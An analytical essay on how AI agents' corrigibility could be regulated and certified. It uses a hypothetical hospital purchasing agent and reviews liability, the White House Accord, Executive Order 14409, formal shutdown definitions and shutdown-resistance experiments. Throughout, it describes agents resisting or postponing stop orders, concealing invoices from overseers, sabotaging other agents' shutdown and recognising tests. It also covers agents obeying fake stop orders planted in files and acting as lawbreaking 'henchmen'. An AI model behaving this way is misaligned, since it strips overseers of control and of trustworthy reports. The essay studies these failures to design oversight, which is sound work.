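Many critics of certification would let the hospital decide whether to keep its purchasing agent. They would rely on the law that already applies to the hospital and its suppliers, the hospital's contract with the vendor, and AI companies' own safety commitments. They need only believe that a new certifying body would cost more than the extra safety is worth, even if they doubt that agents are corrigible.

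### Whether AI needs its own regulator

In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), the R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that legislatures usually create agencies to gain expertise they lack. Although all AI shares a core of technical knowledge, deciding whether to allow a particular use takes knowledge of that use, and the risks of AI in policing have little in common with its risks in music. Dozens of agencies already have this knowledge, and some, such as the Food and Drug Administration, can take unsafe products off the market. The institute warns that an agency in charge of every use of AI would be "a shadow legislator" rather than a specialist.

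Harms may be easiest to judge where people use the agent. For a hospital's purchasing agent, whether it should halt at once or finish an order for saline first depends on how long the wards' stock will last. A hospital regulator can judge that better than an office that also certifies trading agents and video games.

R Street would fill regulatory gaps by first strengthening the agencies that know each industry. The argument for relying on those agencies works better against licensing AI in general than against checking corrigibility. An agent that hides an invoice from a finance director and one that hides a trade from a compliance officer may run on the same model and have the same fault. If 400 products run on that model, spread evenly over 20 sectors, each sector's regulator sees only 20 of them and may mistake the first concealment for an isolated bug. Stronger agencies could help with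 those 20 products, but they would not obviously cover a developer's internal tests, which is where the Hugging Face attack began, before any sector had a product to regulate.

### How a financial regulator reaches an agent

Suppose a British bank uses an agent, built on the same model as the hospital's, to make payments for its customers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can supervise this without licensing the agent, because it already supervises the bank. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named managers answer for parts of the bank's work. (The certificates are for staff, not software.)

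*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines this regime alongside UK data protection law, UK rules for online platforms and the EU's AI Act. All four require firms to identify risks, set up safeguards, monitor for failures and correct them. The FCA could apply each of these duties to corrigibility. It could ask the responsible manager whether the bank had tested the agent for hidden payments, how staff would stop it, who reads its logs, and what the bank changed after the last failure. A manager who couldn't answer would be in trouble even if the agent turned out to be corrigible.

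The hospital's own agent is harder to reach this way. The FCA supervises the bank that holds the hospital's account, so it can press the bank to freeze payments quickly, but it has no say in how the hospital buys saline. The hospital's regulator would oversee that, and it may care little about a hidden $200 overpayment compared with a ward running out of supplies. If the hospital connected the agent to the pharmacy's patient records, data protection law would apply too, but mainly to what the agent did with those records.

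Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, doubt that the present approach will work even for the bank. Regulators hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control, and an agent that chooses its own means is harder to foresee and control. Knowledge is also scattered. The developer doesn't know how customers will use the model, and the hospital using it may never hear about the failures the developer knows of. The vendor in between is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The FCA's own Mills Review (2026) warned of "a potential gap" between the outcomes of AI decisions and the regulator's ability to identify who is responsible.

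They propose regulating developers and vendors and making supervision active, because oversight after the event no longer controls the risk. They also note that where autonomous systems run physical processes, sector regulation tends to rely on testing and certification before use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, in effect includes a driving test for the vehicle. Relying on existing regulators may therefore change who issues the certificate without removing the need for one.

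### Making companies pay for the damage

Liability doesn't require any official to know the right test. A vendor that must repay whatever the agent spends after a stop order has a strong reason to find out whether the agent obeys. The hospital could go further by contract, requiring the bank to hold payments for 24 hours and the vendor to carry insurance and report any model update before switching to it.

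For the developer described earlier, twelve more weeks of testing would cost $24 million in sales and prevent an expected $50 million of damage. If courts made it pay for all the damage it caused, it would choose to test, with no regulator involved. But this depends on two conditions:

- **The developer expects to pay.** Testing is worth its cost only if the chance that a court will hold the developer liable is above 48%.
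- **The developer can pay.** The accident would do $10 billion of damage. A developer with $2 billion can lose no more than that, so testing saves it only $10 million and it releases at once. It needs at least $4.8 billion to lose, in assets or insurance, before testing pays.

Nobody knows how courts will treat damage by agents. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs allege a breach of California's computer-fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of liability, because investors are evidently reading about the risk. But a developer that cannot tell whether its chance of paying damages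 is 20% or 80% does not know whether extra testing is worthwhile.

Courts also act late. The hospital can wait two years to recover $8,000, but damages cannot undo a death or restore control of an agent that has copied itself around the world. And contracts protect only the parties who sign them. Hugging Face, for example, had no chance to negotiate the terms of OpenAI's test.

### Whether a certificate makes buyers careless

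A certificate can do harm by making customers less careful. Suppose the purchasing agent has a 2% chance of concealing fraudulent invoices, and the finance director reviews every payment weekly because she doesn't trust it. She can lose at most $50,000 before noticing, so her expected loss is at most $1,000. A certifier then has the vendor reduce the chance to 0.5%. Reassured, the director starts reviewing payments every twelve weeks instead. This saves her time, but she can now lose up to $600,000, which raises her maximum expected loss to $3,000 even though the agent is safer.

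R Street gives two reasons to expect certificates to mislead. First, people auditing an algorithm, unlike those checking a ledger, must weigh values such as safety and privacy against each other, and no correct ranking exists. Second, companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them.

A regulator could reduce the danger by making the weekly review a condition of the certificate. It also has less reason to worry about carelessness if the alternative is an untested promise, which can reassure people just as much. For example, President Trump told reporters that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with no penalties, "really is a form of protection" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

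### Delay and incumbents

Suppose the purchasing agent saves each of 200 hospitals $5,000 a week. A six-month wait for approval would cost them $26 million in lost savings. If the agent would resist 100 stop orders a year without the approval process, and each one cost a hospital its full weekly allowance of $50,000, the losses would be $5 million a year. Even if approval prevented all of those losses, it would take more than five years to pay for itself, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the agent several times. This is a very good argument when the agent has a spending cap and a bank can freeze its account, but it does not apply when there is no cap on the harm an agent could do.

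The cost of applying also weighs more heavily on small vendors. If an application costs $3 million, a vendor with 200 hospital customers pays $15,000 per hospital, while a start-up with ten pays $300,000. R Street adds that established companies that help to write the rules gain by raising their rivals' costs. It was struck by how warmly senators received Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a May 2023 hearing where witnesses backed regulation and some backed licences.

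Rules that apply only to the largest developers, like those in the Senate's testing bill, avoid most of this problem. Voluntary arrangements can favour incumbents too. The six companies behind the White House Accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

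Industry leaders have had some success with the argument about delay. An early draft of Executive Order 14409 asked developers for 90 days of access to advanced models before release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued this would slow products down. Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* recounts that Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The order he signed on 2 June asks for no more than 30 days of access.

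### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". Its third section gives officials 60 days to set up a classified process and a voluntary framework. The process measures how well AI models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who get access next.

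Under Section 3(c) of the executive order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the text forbids this.

The clause limits only what officials can create under that one section. It does not stop Congress from creating a licence or officials from using other powers. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic ten days later, for example, relied on export law. With a licence, the company would at least have known what it had to do to keep selling.

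The order does little to check corrigibility, because its tests measure what a model can do to computers rather than whether it accepts correction. The hospital also could not see the results. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework, but he had not published it by October.

The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise using existing criminal law to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". That works when a thief sends an agent to steal data, but it is much harder to say whom to prosecute when an agent breaks in unasked.

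The arrangement may not last. Biden's executive order of October 2023 assigned some similar tasks, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company should:

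1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways
2. have an internal team check that these controls work
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
4. have an independent committee of the board oversee the results

The Accord has attractions for someone who distrusts a new agency. It covers training as well as deployment, so it should reach unreleased models. Like Hadfield, The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points to the companies' expertise and how quickly detailed rules go out of date. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the White House that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

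But the signatories can walk away from the Accord. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* carries an assessment by a former staff member of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. Any government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody can show that a company has broken them. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall said the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

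The Accord also leaves gaps in the hospital's case. "Alignment" could include corrigibility, but the Accord does not specify what auditors should test. The vendor that wrote the harness did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign either.

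The Accord became more definite on 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

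The Accord itself allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The FRONTIER Act, a House bill sponsored by a Republican and a Democrat, contains many of the same principles, including independent evaluation. It would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), an outline the Democratic sponsor released on 19 November would instead let more protective state laws stand.

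Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the Accord. The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but they would need Republican votes in both chambers to override a veto.

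## Whether corrigibility can be written as a testable standard

Auditors working under the White House Accord will need a standard, and certifiers will need one even more because they have to pass or fail an agent. The rule "The agent stops when a principal tells it to" would be easy to test, but the hospital's purchasing agent could satisfy it while doing most of what the rule is supposed to prevent.

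### What "stop" has to mean

An agent that halts on command after cancelling one saline order but before placing the next has fully obeyed, but it leaves a hospital ward short of saline. *Human Control* gives a larger example, a system running an electricity network, which may be dangerous to switch off directly. The paper suggests that a system should ideally stop influencing the world when it shuts down and responsibly return control to the user.

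An agent could use the word "responsibly" as an excuse to carry on, so a regulator would have to define it precisely. The vendor could file a list of operations that the agent may finish after a stop order, with a time limit of, say, ten minutes. Continuing any other operation, or going past the limit, would count as resistance. The principals would also need a separate order that means "halt now, whatever the consequences".

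Holtman considers it very hard to define a safe full shutdown before the agent has started. He would rather build agents that quickly accept authorised changes to their goals, so that people can specify the shutdown steps when they need them. The director could then tell the agent to place the saline order before stopping. This approach is closer to what a hospital wants, but it is harder to test because there are far more possible corrections than stop orders.

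An agent can also stop while something it started keeps going. In Holtman's car factory, the main agent can build a second assembly line run by a sub-agent, and a sub-agent that obeys stop signals takes no more resources to build than one that ignores them. His basic corrigible agent is indifferent between the two, but an extra term in its reward makes it choose the one that obeys. Even then, it has no incentive to make a line stoppable if that line builds only petrol engines, because its shutdown goal counts only finished petrol cars.

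A rule about helpers therefore needs a definition of "helper". Holtman imagines an agent that subsidises a hobby club where people build petrol engines. The agent should probably stop the subsidy, but it is much less clear that it should disband the club. He suggests property rights as a starting point for drawing the boundary. On that principle, the purchasing agent would have to cancel a weekly reorder it had set up in the hospital's name, but could leave the supplier's own sales software alone. Testers could make the agent keep a register of everything it starts, then compare the register with the bank's and suppliers' records.

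Suppose the agent replies to the stop order that Ward 6 has nine hours of saline left, and then stops. The director would want to know that, so it would be a mistake to treat every objection as resistance. But an agent can also use a warning to lobby against the stop. A reasonable rule would let the agent state relevant facts once, provided they are true and don't delay the stop. Testers could order some stops that would harm the wards and some that wouldn't. If the agent gives equally alarming warnings in both cases, it is probably using them to keep itself running.

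### Shutdown instructability

An agent could follow all these rules and still hide whatever would have made the director order a stop. *Human Control* deals with this case through a formal property called shutdown instructability, which has three conditions:

1. **Obedience.** If the human orders a shutdown, the system is certain to shut down, including any sub-agents.
2. **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the human orders a shutdown whenever stopping would be better for the human than carrying on, judged by the information the human has and what the agent really does.
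3. **Caution.** Shutting the agent down does the human no harm on average.

The paper proves that an agent meeting all three conditions does the human no net harm on average.

Obedience includes following orders that nobody would normally give. If a standard covered only the orders people actually gave, an agent could meet it by making sure they never gave any. Testers should therefore sometimes order the agent to stop for no reason, at moments when a real finance director would be satisfied with its work.

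An agent can fail the vigilance condition by staying silent. Suppose the agent saves the hospital $5,000 in an ordinary week, but in one week out of ten a fraudulent supplier takes the full $50,000 allowance. If the agent reports the suspicious invoice, the director stops it in the bad weeks and the hospital keeps the savings from the good ones. If the agent hides the invoice, she sees the same clean records every week. The hospital then loses an average of 0.1 × $50,000 − 0.9 × $5,000 = $500 a week, so she ought to stop the agent whenever she sees clean records. She doesn't, because she believes them. The agent fails the condition even though it has told no lie and disobeyed no order.

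A certifier could measure whether an agent's reports give staff the information they need to decide when to stop it. One group of finance staff would see only the agent's reports on 100 simulated weeks, and another would see the complete records. If 20 of the weeks warrant a stop, and staff with the records stop 18 of them while staff with the reports stop nine, the reports are leaving out something important. The comparison would also catch an agent that buries an important invoice among 400 routine alerts. It takes a lot of staff time, but testers don't have to prove that the agent intended to conceal anything. *Human Control* argues that a definition based on behaviour is easier to test because it requires no access to the agent's internals.

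Caution also rules out an agent making itself indispensable, which would leave even a vigilant director with no good reason to stop it. The purchasing agent could make itself indispensable by letting the contracts with backup suppliers lapse. An inspector could check for this by having staff run purchasing without the agent for a week.

Holtman's simulations show that an agent can run into a similar problem without trying to avoid a stop. His basic corrigible agent would not make even one fewer car to protect the equipment it would need after the button press. He therefore added a sixth condition to the five of Soares and colleagues, requiring the agent to maintain whatever it needs to shut down properly. In another run, the agent interrupted production just before the press to install an upgrade for petrol cars, which it never used. The design that removes the agent's interest in preventing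 a stop also makes it plan as if the stop will never come. A purchasing agent built this way might sign a year's contract the day before its replacement arrives. A standard shouldn't count that as resistance, but it might cap the length of contracts.

Shutdown instructability works better as a definition than as a standard regulators could apply directly. Vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the human. The paper acknowledges that if developers could write that down exactly, they could build an agent to pursue it and would have much less need for instructions. A regulator would have to use a substitute, such as a list of events that warrant stopping the agent. The definition also requires certainty, which no number of tests can establish.

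Whether an agent meets the definition depends on the human overseeing it as well as on the agent. An agent that keeps an experienced finance director well informed may not do the same for a temporary night clerk, so the certificate would have to state who oversees the agent and how often they check on it. The definition also permits manipulation unrelated to shutdown, as long as the agent does enough good to outweigh it. The paper's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A regulator would need a separate rule against such manipulation.

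With these repairs, the standard for the purchasing agent might read:

| Draft requirement | What could still slip through |
|---|---|
| After a stop order, the agent starts nothing new and finishes only listed operations, within ten minutes | An agent that recognises the test |
| Everything the agent started in the hospital's name stops too | A helper using an account that nobody knows about |
| The agent may state relevant facts once, without delaying the stop | A true warning that leaves something out |
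| Staff who rely on its reports stop it about as reliably as staff with full records | A kind of concealment that the testers did not plant |
| Staff can take over within a day without causing shortages | Dependence that builds up after the inspection |

A regulator could enforce each of these, and none of them uses the word "corrigible".

### Ranked objectives

Nayebi approaches the problem from the other end, by specifying how to build the agent. His design gives it five objectives, in order of priority:

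1. Wait for a human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid effects that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds up a weighted score for each objective. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on lower objectives can outweigh the loss from breaching a higher one. In the simplest case, where the task score runs from −1 to 1 and every lasting side effect counts in full, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. If the agent acts without approval, its top score drops from +1 to −1 and it loses 14 points. The most it could gain is 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for avoiding side effects and 2 for the task, 13 in total, so it waits for approval. If it lies, it loses 8 points and can gain at most 5.

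Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell no lies and keep its impact to a minimum, and only then to do the task as well as it can. Always waiting takes a lot of staff time, since someone has to approve every order, even if the purchasing agent places 400 a week. The theorem does not cover a vendor's agent that takes 40 actions between reviews.

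The third objective also lets the agent withhold information. Nayebi concedes in his proof that a true message can omit crucial information, and an agent that says nothing gets the full score for truthfulness. Where several true messages have equally little impact, the agent picks the one that most increases its task score. That is harmless if the score captures what the director wants, but if it rewards only low prices, the agent may ask her to approve a cheap order and leave out what it knows about the supplier. The fourth objective limits the damage, but reports would still need to be compared with full records.

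A real developer would have to train the agent to estimate these scores, and training leaves errors. Nayebi shows that the chance of a failure in one round grows in proportion to the errors. With the weights above, if the agent planned perfectly and its estimate of the total score was never off by more than 0.001, the chance of a failure in one round would be at most about 0.9%. The error must stay within that limit in every situation, so a tester who measured average accuracy on a sample would not have shown that the guarantee applies.

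The guarantee weakens over many steps. It requires an agent that heavily discounts future rewards, meaning that it has a low discount factor, the number by which it multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Nayebi says this factor must be below one-third in the best case, but his conditions seem to require less than one-ninth, because the weight on side effects is the smallest of the four safety weights and must still exceed a quantity that grows with all four. If the factor is too high, the developer has to cap the agent's rewards, which Nayebi describes as common practice.

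Even with a discount factor of one-third, the limit on the chance of failure over ten steps is almost 30,000 times the limit for the first step. The agent won't necessarily fail, but the theorem guarantees very little about a week of purchasing unless the errors are tiny. A higher discount factor, with capped rewards, makes the limit grow more slowly from step to step but magnifies the errors in the learned scores.

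Nayebi also promises a net benefit to people, but for agents that take many steps, this holds only if the worst safe outcome is at least as good as the best possible result of a single step. Few real tasks meet this condition. The promise also assumes a vigilant human, which the hospital lacks when the finance director is busy.

A certifier can still use the design as a list of things to ask for. A developer that claimed to follow it would have to show the separate scores, the weights and the largest known errors. Most developers could not, because they train their models on a single combined reward. Nayebi proves that no such reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment where the agent can shut itself down, tamper with its reward, and benefit from outcomes that people consider catastrophic. He suggests ways to measure each objective on current language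 models, but says the measures of honesty and side effects work for short chats and need much richer data for agents that use tools for hours.

### What a certifier can and cannot verify

Nayebi proves that no certifier can have a program that determines, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that violates corrigibility if that program eventually finishes and otherwise sits idle. A perfect checker for agents would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can solve it. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that use existing proposals for AI-assisted oversight, such as debate between two AI systems.

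The result rules out a method that works for every agent in every environment, but it may still be possible to verify the hospital's purchasing agent. Nayebi lists three ways forward, which are to restrict the kinds of agent, accept statistical evidence, or rely on layers of detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to restrict the kinds of agent and chooses the other two. But a regulator that can refuse approval could impose a restriction by requiring the vendor to submit a design simple enough to check. It could reject any other design without having to show that the agent is dangerous.

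A certifier can do a more limited check, covering only a fixed number of steps, by running the agent repeatedly in a simulated environment and estimating how often it breaks the rules. Nayebi shows that the computing time stays manageable and that the check need reveal only a verdict of safe or unsafe. Revealing only the verdict would address the objection of developers who refuse testing because it would expose their model's weights or their customers' records.

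Under the procedure in Nayebi's proof, an agent counts as safe if its estimated rate of violations is below one in four, so an agent that resisted 1% of stop orders would usually pass. A certifier can set a stricter threshold, but that requires many more runs. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000, for example, takes about 30,000.

The certificate should also list how many steps the tests covered. Nayebi has in mind tests that run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), whereas the purchasing agent works for months. If the tests cover 40 actions, the regulator could require a review after every 40. But the agent would still have its stored files, open orders and sent emails after a review, so the testers would have to start some runs from the situations in which earlier runs ended.

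### Whose order counts

Every draft so far refers to a principal, but several people might claim to be the principal of the hospital's agent. Holtman asks which parties should be allowed to press the stop button, and when. He notes that an agent's owners may profit from behaviour that the rest of society wants to stop. For example, the hospital may be pleased with a purchasing agent that gets cheap saline by misleading suppliers. He adds that emergency services may need to stop a fast and powerful agent without asking its owners first.

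The standard could treat stopping differently from other corrections. Any recognised principal could stop the agent, but restarting it or changing its goals would require the agreement of a named senior principal. If the vendor says stop and the hospital says carry on, the agent stops. This errs on the side of caution, but either party could misuse it. A vendor in a fee dispute could halt the hospital's purchasing, so the contract would have to specify when the vendor may stop the agent.

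Ranking the principals doesn't help if the one at the top is dishonest. Suppose the finance director is the fraudster, and she tells the agent to pay a company she secretly owns and delete the record. A human clerk might refuse or call the police, but an agent that accepted every instruction and correction from her would comply.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its principal. They argue that such agents could be better accomplices than people. An agent would not testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and its memory might be erasable. It might also hide its crimes from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. The danger is greatest in government, because unlawful orders there have usually needed officials willing to carry them out.

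One proposal is to make agents loyal to their principals only within the law, at least where the stakes are high. The limit is law rather than ethics because people largely agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. Such an agent would refuse to make a fraudulent payment.

An agent can refuse to help with fraud and still be corrigible if the standard distinguishes between refusing to act and refusing to stop. For example, if a hospital director tells the agent to make a fraudulent payment to her company, it may decline, but it still shuts down if she tells it to. She can't use the agent to commit the fraud, but she can shut it down to keep it from reporting her, so the hospital needs a log that she can't delete.

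The distinction is not enough when a principal wants to modify the agent. The director might persuade the vendor to remove the agent's respect for the law. An agent that resists the change is not corrigible, but one that accepts it obeys the law only for as long as its principals want it to. The best solution is probably to let the agent accept the change and to punish the people who made it. O'Keefe and colleagues offer sample rules that would do this. One would require anyone developing an agent to take reasonable care that it follows the law. Others would make a company strictly liable for deploying an agent that doesn't, and a person liable for knowingly using one.

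A legislature could borrow the first of these, the reasonable-care rule, and replace "law following" with "corrigible". Courts could enforce the rule immediately because they are used to deciding what reasonable care means, and it would not go out of date when a new test appeared. But courts act late, and O'Keefe and colleagues would not rely on such rules alone where the risks are high. They would require government AI agents to reach a minimum score in an evaluation before deployment, but they are unsure how much to require of private companies.

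### What official texts and developers' rules require

Current official texts cover parts of this. The EU AI Act requires only a way to interrupt the system, while the Senate's testing bill and the AI Kill Switch Act also cover concealment. The Kill Switch Act refers to a "lawful" instruction to shut down, which excludes orders from a thief but does not establish whether the vendor's or the hospital's instructions take priority. Neither bill has an obvious requirement for caution, so an agent that made itself indispensable might comply with both.

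The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to naming corrigibility. Developers can voluntarily follow it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter lists propensities that developers of the most capable models should consider as possible sources of serious risk, including misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to having goals modified, power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems, and lawlessness. It lists resistance to correction separately from lawlessness, which fits the distinction between an incorrigible agent and a henchman.

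An agent cannot pass or fail the Code's list of propensities, because the Code lets developers choose their own measures and decide how much risk is acceptable. The word "harmful" is also open to dispute. A developer could say that a model did no harm by delaying a retraining order for an hour, whereas a certifier would want to record the delay whatever its effect.

Developers' own rules are more specific about how a model should behave. O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight. The model may object openly or decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. This is close to the rule for an agent that warns and then obeys. OpenAI's Model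 Spec forbids its models from adopting self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

Both companies also rank the principals, putting their own rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds on the model, then those of the user. At the hospital, the vendor therefore ranks above the finance director unless the vendor's instructions give her more authority. A certifier would have to read those instructions as well as the developer's published rules, and check that the vendor's instructions name her, specify what she can order, and specify what the agent should do when she and the head of purchasing disagree.

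## Whether tests before release predict behaviour after it

A certifier could test the hospital's purchasing agent against every line of a well-written standard and still misjudge how it will behave at work. The agent may meet situations that the tests left out, or it may behave differently because it can tell a test from real work. Researchers have run shutdown tests on leading models since 2025, but the results vary so much with the setting that no single rate means much.

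### The Palisade experiments

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known early test. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes it, a model worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Several leading models sometimes resisted shutdown to complete the task, according to BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*.

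In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the results better than self-preservation did. Suppose the head of purchasing tells the hospital's agent to finish the month's orders, and a system message then announces a shutdown at noon. If the agent keeps ordering, it may only have misjudged which instruction takes priority. The reply also reports that Google's Gemini model showed signs of treating the test as a possible simulation. Its written reasoning often included questions about whether the setup was a trick, or whether the real puzzle was to deal with the shutdown notice and still succeed at the maths.

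The reply accepts that small differences in instructions can change a model's behaviour in surprising ways, and that developers can't be sure their instructions cover every situation. A hospital whose agent keeps paying invoices after a stop order has much the same problem whatever the cause, but the cause matters for predicting how the agent will behave later. Clearer instructions should largely fix a misunderstanding, while an agent that wanted to keep running might follow clear instructions only when someone was watching.

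*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions how much the experiments reveal about future systems in situations where resistance would be catastrophic, since very little is at stake when a model answers one more maths question.

### Stop orders in the middle of ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed much of the ambiguity in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off a recording of an agent at work partway through, inserted a stop order, and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone or refuse. It could also ask the harness to check the order's digital signature to find out whether the order came from its trusted operator. The researchers counted postponing, refusing or doing any more of the task as non-compliance.

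The researchers took 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a set of software faults to repair; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They inserted six versions of the order at ten points in each recording, which gave 3,000 responses per model from each source and 63,000 across all seven models. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

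In smaller experiments, the researchers removed the signature check and also planted fake stop orders in files the agent read during its task. The first four columns of figures show how often each model failed to comply with a genuine order, and the last column shows how often it obeyed a fake one.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Fake orders obeyed, out of 32 |
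|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A certifier who tested Qwen only on SWE-bench would expect it to disobey about 9 stop orders in 1,000. On Terminal-Bench, also a set of computing tasks, it disobeyed 117 in 1,000. The ranking of models also changes between settings, with DeepSeek the worst in one and Qwen the worst in the other two.

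A certifier shouldn't simply prefer the model that stops most readily, because that model may also obey fake orders. Gemini obeyed 26 of the 32 fake orders, so a fraudulent supplier could perhaps halt a purchasing agent built on it by writing a stop order into an invoice. Qwen obeyed none of them, but without a signature check it also disobeyed nearly half of the genuine orders. If a test reports only one of these errors, an agent can score well on it by making the other.

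A signature check helps with both, but some models disobeyed even after using it. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the harness had confirmed that the order was genuine. In these responses, the models most often said that the task came first. Others said they had nearly finished. One order warned Kimi that it had used 95% of its budget and told it to stop, but Kimi treated this as a reason to hurry. The models' own explanations may not be the real causes of their disobedience.

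Disobedience also varied with the wording and timing of the order. On SWE-chat, the models disobeyed 2.7% of the time when plainly ordered to stop, but only 0.3% of the time when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. DeepSeek's disobedience rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a task to 6.1% near the end, while Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. A tester who always gave the same order at the halfway point would have missed these differences.

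The method has two limits for a certifier. On the two benchmarks, the researchers did not run the commands the models proposed, so the models never dealt with the consequences. Every test also begins when the order arrives, so it can't show whether the agent had tried to prevent the order.

### Agents that protect one another

Suppose the hospital adds a second agent to chase late deliveries, and the finance director asks the purchasing agent to shut it down. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026), by Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, tested 17 models in this kind of situation. According to Financial Express, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of the multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% in control experiments.

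etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that the researchers also gave the agents no task to finish and told them only to explore their surroundings. This answers part of the objection to Palisade's experiments, because the agents had no unfinished work to put ahead of the shutdown.

But this also makes 38.3% a poor forecast for working agents. When the researchers gave the agents a task unrelated to the shutdown, the interference almost disappeared. It returned when completing the task would trigger the shutdown. Interference also fell considerably when shutdown seemed routine in the agents' surroundings, and it fell when the agent to be shut down was a stranger. Larger groups interfered more, as did agents facing a shutdown that looked final. An explicit ban on interfering reduced the rate but not to zero.

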